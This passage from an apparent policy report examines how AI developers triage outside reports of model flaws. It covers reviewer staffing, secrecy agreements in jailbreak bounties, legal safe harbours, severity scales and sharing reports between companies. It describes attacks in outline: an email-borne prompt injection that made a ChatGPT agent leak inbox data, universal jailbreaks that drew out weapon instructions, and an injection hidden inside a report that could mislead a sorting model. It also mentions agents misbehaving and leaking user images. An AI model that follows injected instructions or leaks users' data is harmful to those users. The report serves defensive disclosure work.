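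Longer forms collect more of these details, but not in proportion to their length. Longpre and colleagues counted 11 kinds of information in OpenAI's bug bounty form, which has 7 fields, 4 of them required. They counted 19 kinds in MITRE's form, which has 53 fields, 15 of them required.

FLARE-AI, the group's own tool, covers 22 kinds of detail in at most 30 fields. The group chose both the list of details and the design of the form, so a high score was likely. The group has not yet measured whether the tool speeds up triage. Tests with security researchers did lead to some small, useful changes, such as an "unknown" option. Without one, a parent who doesn't know which model was involved has to guess or give up, and a wrong guess is worse for the triager than a blank.

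### How a queue grows

Suppose a developer receives 600 reports a day and each takes an average of 12 minutes to review. A reviewer with 360 working minutes a day can handle 30 reports, so the developer needs 20 reviewers. If it has 15, they handle 450 reports a day and the backlog grows by 150. After 20 working days, 3,000 reports are waiting, and a new one will wait nearly seven working days if reports are reviewed in order.

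Twenty reviewers are probably too few. If reports arrive seven days a week and reviewers work five, the developer needs 28, before allowing for holidays. The average of 12 minutes is also optimistic. If 2% of the reports take a full working day each, those 12 reports will occupy another 12 people every day. Poor forms also add work. If missing details add three minutes to each report, the original estimate of 20 reviewers rises to 25.

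Waits can be long even when there are enough reviewers on average, because reports arrive unevenly and some take much longer than others. For a single reviewer, queueing theory gives a simple estimate of the average wait before work on a report begins:

wait = S × ρ / (1 − ρ)

S is the average time a report takes to review, and ρ (rho) is the load, the share of the reviewer's working time that incoming reports fill. The formula assumes that reports arrive at random, that review times vary widely, and that the reviewer handles reports in the order they arrive. As the load approaches 100%, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the wait grows without limit.

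The table applies the formula to one specialist who checks jailbreaks involving biological weapons, at an average of half a working day each.

| Load | Reports per working day | Average wait before work begins |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | Half a working day |
| 80% | 1.6 | 2 working days |
| 90% | 1.8 | 4.5 working days |
| 95% | 1.9 | 9.5 working days |
| 99% | 1.98 | 49.5 working days |

From the second row to the fourth, the number of reports rises by only 19%, but the wait becomes almost five times as long. A specialist who is busy 80% of the time has very little room for more work, though a manager might reasonably think otherwise.

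Large teams that share one queue do much better, because a free reviewer can take the next report while a colleague is stuck on a hard one. With 21 reviewers for the 600 daily reports, the average wait under the same assumptions would be about nine minutes. But this team would still cope badly with a surge. If a faulty update doubled the number of reports to 1,200 for one day, the team would finish the day with 570 unread. It can read only 30 more reports a day than usually arrive, so catching up would take 19 working days, compared with three for a team of 25.

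This suggests that the longest delays will affect reports that need a rare specialist and reports that arrive just after a bad update. Both kinds are likely to include reports of serious problems.

### How many people read reports

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to publish how many people read outside reports or how long reporters typically wait. The nearest thing to a headcount is for a different job, reviewing users' conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a "small team" that reviews conversations in which the company has detected a user planning to harm others. The team can take action itself, for example by banning the account. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that searches through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing content.

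A shortage of people to read flagged chats is only weak evidence that the reporting channels are also short of readers, because the two kinds of message differ. A reporter has chosen to write to the company and expects an answer, while the person in a flagged chat hasn't asked anyone to read it and may not know that anyone will. The shortage does suggest that OpenAI has let at least one safety queue grow larger than its readers can manage.

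*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked internal documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models. OpenAI hired hundreds of contractors to do this, according to *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* (Ferreira, 2026). These contractors couldn't simply move to triage, which requires people who can reproduce a fault and know whom to tell. But a company that can recruit and train hundreds of people to read chats could presumably recruit 20 or 30 to read reports.

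In a policy on security vulnerabilities, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it would aim to acknowledge reports within three business days, the same period that Anthropic promises for its security channel. OpenAI set no deadline for investigating or fixing a vulnerability, and promised updates only when there is "noteworthy information to share". The policy excludes jailbreaks and other problems with a model's behaviour.

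### Reports that got no useful answer

The email that Rich Barton-Cooper sent to xAI in October 2025 should have been easy to prioritise. It described a universal jailbreak and included screenshots of several extremely harmful answers. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, one partly blacked-out screenshot showed the model explaining how to build a chemical weapon capable of mass destruction. xAI sent only an automated reply, and nobody outside the company can tell whether a person opened the email. xAI may have fixed the jailbreak without answering, which would have protected users but left Barton-Cooper with no way to check.

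In 2025, OpenAI took seven weeks to answer a report of a possible data leak. The pseudonymous security researcher requilence (2025) had been using one of its models to transcribe long audio files, and the model sometimes returned text unrelated to the recording. One result, a detailed financial report on a company in Kazakhstan, looked like the answer to another customer's question, so on 29 May requilence sent an encrypted email to OpenAI's disclosure address. The email received only an automated acknowledgement, and a follow-up on 10 June got no reply from a person either.

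On 15 July, after waiting 45 days, a common period in software security, requilence published a warning without technical details. OpenAI's security team wrote the next morning to explain that audio above a certain limit had reached the model as an empty request, and the model had then made up text from a random starting point. There had been no leak, and a fix was already live. requilence apologised for the mistake and noted that the figures in the Kazakh report were suspiciously round and did not match public records.

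The report described a real fault but got its cause wrong. Anyone at OpenAI who could see what the model had received would have had a good chance of spotting the empty request. Instead, OpenAI's silence led a careful researcher to tell the public that customers' private conversations were exposed.

Triagers can also dismiss a valid report. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) described receiving what looked like another person's medical information during ordinary use of ChatGPT. A triager on Bugcrowd, the platform that runs OpenAI's bounties, closed the report as "Not reproducible" and asked for proof of impact. Uzonyi filed a related report, which was marked as a duplicate, and then a third with "URGENT" in the title. Eventually, a broader internal review at OpenAI confirmed an underlying technical problem that "occurred only in narrow conditions". The company reopened the report, gave it the highest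 priority rating and paid $2,000.

Uzonyi wrote that the text was another user's real data. OpenAI did not confirm this, acknowledging only that the output appeared to contain potentially sensitive information unrelated to the conversation. The case still shows a weakness in ordinary triage. A language model can invent a convincing medical record, so a triager can't tell an invention from a leak by reading it, and failing to reproduce the output proves little either way. Someone has to compare the text with the company's own records, which Uzonyi could not do and the first triager apparently did not do.

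OpenAI was slow in other security cases too. On 18 June 2025, researchers at the security company Radware reported that a hidden instruction in an email could make a ChatGPT agent send private data from the user's inbox to an attacker. According to heise online's *ShadowLeak*, OpenAI took about six weeks to fix the flaw and gave the researchers little feedback. It marked the problem as fixed on 3 September, 11 weeks after the report. Six weeks may be reasonable for a difficult fix, but the further five weeks before official confirmation are harder to justify, since sending it would have taken a few minutes.

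PromptArmor, another security company, reported a weakness in the page where OpenAI's business customers view logs of their applications' conversations. OpenAI closed the report as "Not applicable" after four follow-ups. PromptArmor then published its research so that customers could take precautions. OpenAI may have had a good reason to reject the report, but PromptArmor and those customers couldn't learn the reason from the label alone.

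These cases don't show how often reports go unanswered, because people write about the reports that went badly and rarely about a prompt, polite reply. OpenAI probably appears so often because it has more users than most developers. Published response times would settle the question, but only the developers have the data.

### Whether staffing explains the silence

A staff shortage is the most obvious explanation and fits some of what happened. Overloaded teams tend to send automated replies, close reports that are hard to reproduce and skip the final message to the reporter. OpenAI's reply to requilence the morning after publication doesn't rule out a shortage, because an overworked team can still prioritize a report that starts attracting attention.

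Some problems take even the company's own staff a long time to investigate. *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026) reported that two months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, it was still trying to establish everything its misbehaving agents had done. OpenAI announced on the day the article was published that agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. An outsider who had reported one of those images earlier might have waited a long time for an explanation, even if OpenAI had many people reading reports.

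But a shortage of readers doesn't seem to explain several cases at OpenAI. PromptArmor's report went through four follow-ups before the company rejected it, and Uzonyi's went through at least three rounds of review before anyone confirmed the problem. Reviewers spent time on both. Adding reviewers would have produced the same answers sooner, unless they also had better instructions or access to the company's records.

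OpenAI has also failed to act on warnings that many of its staff had read. Before an attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, about a dozen employees discussed the attacker's ChatGPT messages, and some urged senior managers to contact the police, according to The Decoder. OpenAI had suspended the account but decided that the messages did not meet its standard for telling the authorities, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". It contacted the police after the attack. Although these were flagged chats rather than an outside report, the delay clearly came from OpenAI's standard for acting, not from a lack of readers.

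A research finding stalled in a similar way, though the stakes were lower. In March 2025, a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology produced troubling results about heavy users of ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that safety researchers thought of nudging people to take a break during very long sessions. The researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The company didn't act on the idea for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected. If a finding from the company's own research could stall, an email from a stranger would have had even less chance of being acted on.

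Fear of liability could also explain some of the silence, since a reply creates a record that the company knew about a danger. That could be what happened in the xAI case, but the inbox may also have gone unread, or the company may have decided that jailbreaks don't matter much. The explanation doesn't fit Uzonyi's case well, because OpenAI rated that report as critical and paid for it, which created the kind of record that a company worried about lawsuits would want to avoid.

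Priorities seem to explain more of OpenAI's behaviour than a shortage of people does. OpenAI can hire hundreds of contractors, so the number of reviewers it has also reflects its priorities. There is too little evidence about xAI to choose between the two explanations.

### How volume defeated the curl bounty

Even developers who care a great deal can receive more reports than they can answer. This happened at curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, where a small group of maintainers handles security reports. Starting in 2019, the project's bug bounty paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

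Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, announced in January 2026 that the bounty would end on the last day of that month. People were using chatbots to write long, confident reports of vulnerabilities that didn't exist, hoping to be paid. According to Stenberg, more than 15% of reports in earlier years had described real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did. He wrote in 2025 that each report occupied three or four members of the seven-person security team, for half an hour to three hours each.

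Each report takes at least 1.5 hours of work, with three people spending half an hour each. When 15% of reports are real, the team spends about 10 hours for each vulnerability it finds. At 5%, it spends about 30 hours. The vulnerabilities are just as serious, but the maintainers have to stay alert through 19 false reports to notice each one.

Curl still accepts reports, but ending the payments removed both the incentive for people who were only after money and the reward for researchers who had done careful work. An AI developer has far more money than curl to hire reviewers, but it also has far more users, and they can use its own product to write a plausible report with very little effort. A false report about an AI model may be even harder to dismiss than one about curl, because the triager has to run the model many times instead of checking a line of code.

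### Ways to shorten the wait

More reviewers would help most where the queue is already growing, but reviewers also need authority and access. Uzonyi proposes that any report of another person's private data go to a reviewer who can check the company's logs before anyone closes it. Detailed and consistent information, such as dates and diagnostic codes, should trigger the check. The rule is sensible if the reviewer treats such detail as a reason to check the logs, not as proof that the data is real, since requilence's report also contained very specific material that the model had invented. The company would have to limit who can search the logs, because they contain private conversations.

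Specialists who check reports need spare time. If one biologist checks jailbreaks and is busy 95% of the time, people will wait about two working weeks on average. A second biologist sharing the queue would cut the average wait to less than a day. This will look wasteful to a manager, because each biologist would have no reports to check about half the time. They could spend that time testing the model themselves, which is useful work they can interrupt.

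Severity tiers get serious reports read sooner without new staff. Suppose 60 of the 600 daily reports appear urgent. If the 15 reviewers take those first, they can read all 60 on the day they arrive. But they then have time for only 390 of the other 540, which leaves 150 mild-looking reports unread each day. A user who calmly describes a month of strange conversations could wait indefinitely behind people who wrote "URGENT" in the title. To prevent this, the developer could raise a report's priority as it ages and reserve a fixed share of each day's review time for the oldest reports.

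A deadline for a first reply is only useful if a person has to write the reply. Both xAI and OpenAI's disclosure address acknowledged reports automatically, and either company could have met a three-day deadline with those messages while ignoring every email. requilence suggests that people with the power to act should respond within three to five business days. They could say that they have read the report, whether they have been able to reproduce it so far, and when they will write again.

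Deadlines for closing a report are riskier, because a triager can meet them by marking a report "Not reproducible" without investigating it properly, and the developer's figures will still look good. A developer that sets such deadlines should therefore also track how many closed reports it later reopens, and have a second person review a rejection when the reporter asks.

The most promising way to handle the volume of reports is probably to have AI models sort them. OpenAI's alignment blog describes using AI judges to review millions of conversations and find cases where a model behaved badly. For each case, the judges output an explanation of what went wrong, quoted evidence and an estimate of the effect on the user. They found problems that users had openly described and others that users had apparently missed. A similar system could group duplicates, request a missing model version from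 the reporter, and run the 149 attempts that people don't want to run themselves.

Even accurate software would miss some serious reports. Suppose that 6 of the 600 daily reports are truly serious, and that the software flags 95% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would put about 35 reports at the top of the queue, nearly 6 of them serious, and reviewers could read them all in a morning. But it would miss a serious report roughly every three days, or about 110 a year. Those reports would wait longer if the software only reordered the queue, but nobody would read them if it could also close reports, so the developer should leave closing reports to people. Reviewers could also check a random sample of the low-ranked reports each day to estimate how often the software misses serious ones.

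Using a model to sort reports has another weakness, peculiar to AI reports. A report about a prompt injection usually contains the injection, and the model might follow it. At worst, the model could then mark the report that most needs a person's attention as harmless. The sorting model should therefore only be able to label reports, and a second check should look for reports that contain instructions.

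Senders can reduce the volume too. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* requires a security engineer to check that any vulnerability report based on an automated system's findings is accurate and reproducible before OpenAI sends it to another company. If everyone who used AI to search for flaws did this, curl might still have a bounty. A developer can't demand the same from parents and students, who have no engineer to ask, but it could expect it from companies and from researchers who submit reports in bulk.

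Publishing response times would give developers a reason to do all of this, if they choose the figures carefully. A median can hide unanswered reports. If 90 out of 100 reporters hear from a person in under two days and the other 10 never do, the median is still under two days. An average that covers only answered reports hides them too. A developer should publish the share of reports that no person has answered after 7, 30 and 90 days, separately for security reports and reports about a model's behaviour. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want the public to see how long jailbreaks in each model take to fix. With both sets of figures, a researcher could tell whether a month of silence was normal for that company or a sign that the report had got lost.

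## Secrecy agreements, legal risk and disputes over severity

A researcher may decide not to report a problem even when the developer has an open channel that accepts it. The developer may want the researcher to agree to secrecy, the testing may have broken the developer's terms of use, or the researcher may expect the developer to play down the finding.

### What the secrecy agreements cover

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for universal jailbreaks that defeat their safeguards against biological weapons, but researchers must first sign a secrecy agreement. Participants in Anthropic's programme may reveal that it exists and that they belong to it. They need permission to disclose almost anything else, including the test questions, details of the safeguards, the names of other participants and any jailbreak, "even resolved ones". Anthropic may use, share or publish their submissions indefinitely.

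When OpenAI (2025) invited applications for a biological bounty, it wrote that "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA" (non-disclosure agreement). OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) repeated the sentence. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000, but participants still have to sign an NDA.

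Neither company's published terms give a date when the secrecy ends. The table compares them with the terms of two other Anthropic programmes.

| Programme | Secrecy agreement | Publishing a finding | Telling other affected developers | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological jailbreaks | Required | Covered by the agreement | No exception mentioned | Up to $50,000 |
| Anthropic, biological jailbreaks | Required | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | No exception mentioned | Up to $35,000 |
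| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 | Not required | Allowed once the timing is agreed | Allowed | None |
| Anthropic, ordinary security flaws | None mentioned | Allowed after Anthropic confirms in writing | Allowed | Paid |

Someone who won't sign a secrecy agreement gives up the reward and has few other options. They can write to Anthropic's safety inbox or use its public form for biological jailbreaks, if it is still open. At OpenAI, the remaining route seems to be the general form for reporting content. Otherwise they can keep quiet or publish what they found.

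Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe largely critical reactions to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Users objected that participants couldn't speak publicly and had no recourse if OpenAI rejected their work. One wrote that the subject was within their interests but that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". Forum comments don't show how many qualified people stay away. OpenAI and Anthropic could help measure this by publishing how many of the people they accept decline to sign an NDA.

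Signing a secrecy agreement may also prevent a researcher from warning a second company. If a jailbreak works on both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and the researcher submits it to OpenAI's bounty first, Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether the researcher may then tell Anthropic. For ordinary security flaws, Anthropic promises never to restrict reports to other organisations. Until the biological programmes make the same promise, a careful researcher might email every affected developer before signing, at the risk of losing a reward.

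### What secrecy protects and what it hides

Critics of the secrecy agreements, including Barton-Cooper and Gleave, don't want people to publish a working attack before the developer has fixed the flaw. There are also reasons to keep the attack secret afterwards, since the fix may not stop every variation and a rival's model may still be vulnerable.

But it is possible to disclose a failure without explaining how to reproduce it. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. That tells the public something important about the model's safeguards but gives an attacker very little. Barton-Cooper and Gleave similarly mention research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models.

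Developers do publish some bad results. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported that the institute had developed a jailbreak for short exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic has also published good results, such as a test of its defences in which more than 1,700 hours of attempts produced no universal jailbreak. But under the bounty agreements, the company decides which results are made public, so a participant who thinks the published account is too flattering can't correct it.

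Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 shows that a developer can work without a secrecy agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave praise its terms but suspect that Anthropic was more open about cyber jailbreaks because it was under pressure. The US government had just forced it to withdraw Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak.

There is also a principled reason to treat the two subjects differently. In its account of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic cites the security community's view that responsibly published vulnerability reports help defenders more than attackers, because defenders can use the reports to find out what to fix. Nobody can patch the human body against a new pathogen in the same way. This justifies keeping biological recipes secret for much longer, perhaps permanently, but it doesn't explain why a participant can't announce, a year after the fix, that they once broke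 the safeguards.

### Testing that breaks the rules

To find a jailbreak, a researcher usually has to ask a model for something its developer forbids. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that this violates developers' usage policies. Cohen and Sherrets warn in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that broad readings of other common terms, such as bans on "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", can also deter researchers. A script that runs a prompt 149 times to measure an error rate might count as automatic data collection, although developers need that kind of evidence.

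A company could respond by suing the researcher or, more simply, by closing their account. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't name anyone whom a developer has sued for reporting a jailbreak, so the risk of a lawsuit may be small, but a student without a lawyer can't easily judge that risk.

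A safe harbour is supposed to remove doubt about legal risk, but it may not cover problems outside a programme's scope. Anthropic's disclosure policy promises no legal action against people who research and disclose vulnerabilities in accordance with the policy. The policy excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" but invites people to email reports of jailbreaks, so Anthropic asks for these reports without clearly promising not to sue the people who send them. Anthropic also decides, "in our sole determination", whether someone acted in good faith, and the promise doesn't mention account bans.

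US criminal law leaves a similar gap. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would not charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". It more clearly covers a researcher who bypasses a login page than one who persuades a chatbot to encourage a delusion.

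### The March 2025 proposals and what followed

In March 2025, 34 specialists in security, machine learning, law and policy proposed a way to close these gaps. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) called for standard flaw reports, rules of engagement for researchers, broad disclosure programmes with legal protection, and better coordination among the companies a flaw affects. Longpre and Appel explain that a developer would promise not to take legal action unless there was evidence that the researcher had broken the rules of engagement. This is much firmer than a promise that depends on whether the developer thinks the researcher acted in good faith. The paper includes legal wording that developers can copy.

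People from 24 organisations helped write the paper. Google and Microsoft were among them, but OpenAI and Anthropic were not.

The clearest result so far came from HackerOne, which also had people among the authors. In January 2026, it launched a safe harbour for AI research that companies using its platform can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). The safe harbour covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards or produce unintended outputs. A company that adopts it agrees not to take legal action and to support researchers if someone else makes a claim over authorised research. Under HackerOne's guidance, a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and should not withdraw protection afterwards.

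There is little public sign that the largest developers have adopted such terms for model testing. Anthropic's bounty runs on HackerOne, but the programme's May 2026 record had empty fields for both the AI safe harbour and HackerOne's older safe harbour for security research. Anthropic's previous disclosure programme had adopted the older one. The empty fields don't prove that Anthropic refused the terms, and its own legal promise still applies to security research. OpenAI uses a different platform, and its security disclosure policy excludes jailbreaks, so any protection under that policy might not cover them.

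HackerOne's safe harbour also leaves each programme's scope unchanged. A company could adopt it and still exclude jailbreaks, so researchers who found one would be protected but have nowhere to report it.

Developers can reasonably object to unlimited protection, because someone who wants help with a weapon could claim to be a researcher, and banning accounts is one of the few defences a developer can use quickly. Registered testing accounts would help. Anthropic already gives participants in its biological bounty special access to a model for authorised testing, and could offer similar access, with lower limits, to people who want to report other problems. Someone who finds a flaw by accident won't have registered, so the company would also need a way to restore an account after an honest report.

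### When the evidence itself is illegal

A developer's safe harbour can't protect a reporter from prosecution for acts that are illegal even with the developer's permission. The most serious example is child sexual abuse material, whether real or made by a model. Longpre and colleagues describe such cases as strict liability, meaning a person can break the law without intending harm. A reporter who follows the usual advice and runs a prompt 20 times to measure how often it fails could create 20 illegal images, and a screenshot would be another copy.

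Of the 12 reporting forms in their survey, only the one from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, gave guidance on this. None of the four developer forms did, though Google's programme points to its legal form. If someone tells FLARE-AI that a flaw involves such material, the tool stops the normal report and lists the authorities to contact.

Child-safety experts recommended two separate reports. The first would contain the prompts and images and go to an organisation equipped to receive them, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. The second would identify only the affected model and the type of risk. Some experts wanted to remove free-text boxes from the second report, because even a detailed description might count as distributing illegal content. They also wanted the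 warning to appear when someone selects "harms to children" or a human rights category, since not everyone will classify the problem as sexual.

This approach seems better than stopping the report altogether, because the developer learns that its model has a dangerous flaw. If the form also collected the time and a session number, the developer could look for the conversation in its own records without asking the reporter to keep or send anything.

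### Who decides how serious a jailbreak is

Developers grade the reports they receive, and the grade affects both the reward and how quickly they act. Anthropic scores biological jailbreaks against an internal rubric and has discretion over which ones qualify. OpenAI uses fixed test questions, which leave less room for argument, but it could also make smaller discretionary awards in its GPT-5.5 programme. In Gleave's experience, developers listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their own timetable for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act.

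Developers and reporters can disagree in good faith about how severe a problem is. The developer knows which other safeguards might stop an attack, while the reporter may know more biology than the person grading the answers. Their interests also differ, since a company that advertises strong safeguards would like a jailbreak to be minor, and a researcher hoping for money or credit would like it to be major.

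In June 2026 a disagreement of this kind led Anthropic to take a model offline. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of this and, three days after the model's release, barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July.

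Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak was minor. In its tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. While Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS wrote that the severity remained contested and that the government had stressed that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported the jailbreak. Anthropic's comparison, which others could repeat, is good evidence that this technique added little to what attackers could already do. But Anthropic was judging its own product. Most reporters don't have Amazon's standing, and a student who disagreed with Anthropic's severity rating would probably have had to accept it.

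Anthropic then published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The levels run from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each is several times more serious than the last. The level depends on the sum of four scores:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- breadth, or how many different offensive tasks it works on
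- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could obtain the technique

If a jailbreak adds no capability, the grading stops at level 0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would now score zero, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

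Anthropic may set the final grade above the calculated level but not below it. This helps protect reporters, although the company still chooses the four scores.

The discoverability score could create a bad incentive. A technique that is already public gets the highest score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but a researcher who keeps a jailbreak confidential may receive a lower grade than one who posts it online. The Fable 5 programme is unpaid, so nobody loses money as a result. A paid programme should leave discoverability out when it calculates the reward.

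CNAS proposed a different scale, also with four parts: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, whether it keeps working in long conversations and agentic tasks, how dangerous the results are, and how many people could use it. CNAS wants US government agencies to reproduce the attack and grade it. This would remove the developer's conflict of interest, but the agencies would need enough specialists to avoid adding another delay.

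Both scales are meant for jailbreaks, so they would help little with a report like Allan Brooks's. Academics whom Longpre and colleagues consulted noted that flattery by a chatbot may look minor for one person but become severe across millions. FLARE-AI therefore has separate questions about severity for individuals and for society, and a developer's form could do the same.

### Whether fear of lawsuits keeps reports off the record

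*Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) argues that fear of creating evidence for lawsuits discourages companies from recording harm. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, had hoped that companies would collect and share accounts of what went wrong, but eight years after starting work on the database, he wrote that this had not happened as he had hoped.

The legal risk has grown. McGregor notes that in March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that in April 2026 OpenAI testified in favor of a bill that would limit liability for mass harm traceable to advanced AI, then backed away from that position after a public backlash. Anthropic opposed the bill.

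This evidence shows that companies worry about liability, but it doesn't show that any company ignored a report for that reason. The lack of shared records could have other causes, such as competition. Ignoring reports would also be legally risky. The reporter keeps a copy of the email, and an automated reply helps to prove that it arrived, so the company could look worse in court for doing nothing.

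Fear of lawsuits more plausibly affects what companies write down after they read a report. McGregor observes that many companies already collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without the words "harm" or "incident". He advises companies to have their lawyers help turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could get more flaws fixed, but it might also make replies to reporters shorter and vaguer. Companies could reduce this problem with a standard reply that confirms what they reproduced, gives an expected date for a fix, and states that none of this admits legal fault.

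### Better terms for reporters

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want secrecy agreements to keep covering harmful outputs and full prompts, but to let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. A general description might include the model, the kind of harm and the dates of the report and the fix. The period has to end even if the developer hasn't fixed the jailbreak, because otherwise the developer could prevent disclosure indefinitely by doing nothing.

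A general description of an unfixed jailbreak adds little risk in most cases. The main danger is that it would encourage attackers to look for the jailbreak, but they already know that jailbreaks exist, and the UK AI Security Institute has published an automated method for finding them. CNAS describes that method as the strongest approach when it appeared in February 2026. In the rare cases where a description would add more risk, a government testing body could grant a longer delay before publication, so that the developer doesn't decide alone.

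An exception for governments and other affected developers is easier to justify, because the information stays among people who can act on it. Anthropic has already promised to notify the US government quickly of significant jailbreaks, so it has little reason to forbid the researcher from doing the same. The agreement should name the agencies, since some governments might want the jailbreak for their own use. The exception for other developers would probably protect the most people, because a jailbreak that one company fixes may still work on its rivals' models.

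A public grading rubric would let researchers judge a finding before they submit it. Anthropic's cyber scale shows that a developer can publish its criteria without publishing any attacks. Biology is harder, because a very detailed rubric could reveal to an attacker which information matters most. A developer could publish the levels and general criteria but keep the test questions secret.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also propose an appeal to an independent expert. If the company overruled the expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision and include it in published totals. There is a small precedent in a 2024 public testing event at the DEF CON security conference, where an independent panel settled disputes over reported flaws. Appeals would take up the time of already scarce specialists, so a developer could limit them to cases where the two sides' severity ratings differ by at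 least two levels, or where the company has closed a report that the researcher considers critical.

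## Getting one report to every developer it concerns

A flaw in one company's model often affects other companies' models. Suppose a researcher finds that an instruction hidden in a calendar invitation makes AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta send their users' private messages to a stranger. Even if all four companies have capable reviewers and fair terms, the researcher still has to write four reports.

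Each company has its own form. Longpre and colleagues counted 7 fields on OpenAI's bug bounty form, 10 to 12 on Google's, and 9 to 20 on the one Anthropic used until May 2026. A researcher reporting to all three has to complete 17 or 18 required fields, many with the same answers, and still has to contact Meta. The companies' rules also differ. The researcher has to show OpenAI that the attack works often enough, show Google that it affects a victim, and persuade Anthropic that its product is at fault and not just the model's response.

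Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimated in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. In an eight-hour day, that is about 40 minutes per organisation, or nearly three hours for four. A researcher might spend that long reporting a leak of private messages, but would probably report a milder flaw to only one company.

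The company that receives the report has no general duty to tell the others. The incident laws in California, New York and the EU require developers to inform authorities, but not other developers. If OpenAI fixed the flaw within a week and publicly thanked the researcher, an attacker who read the announcement could try the same trick on the other three agents.

A report from an ordinary user usually has to pass through more organizations. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time and the manufacturer only 26% of the time. The parent who notices the wrong dose would therefore most likely tell the pharmacy. For the report to reach every developer whose model might have the same fault, the pharmacy would have to tell the model's developer, and that developer would have to tell its rivals.

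### What developers share with each other

Eight of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, including three of the four developer forms, have some process for sharing reports, though a process for sharing with a government or an affected supplier was enough to count. They found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. They also found no common machine-readable format among the organisations that do share reports, which makes the reports harder to combine and analyse.

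Developers have understandable reasons not to share reports. Telling a rival about a flaw means admitting a weakness, and the reporter may not have agreed to the report being shared. But a company that shares reports can expect to receive some, and may learn of a flaw in its own model before an attacker does.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body launched in 2023, have set up a channel for this. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum had spent the previous year working out with the companies' experts and lawyers what they could share.

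The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes three categories of information that the agreement covers:

- flaws in models, including jailbreaks
- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons

Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, for example to improve safeguards or tests. This presumably stops a company from advertising that a rival's model was jailbroken, which should make it easier for members to admit weaknesses. The Forum also had to build legal and technical systems that protect trade secrets and comply with competition law.

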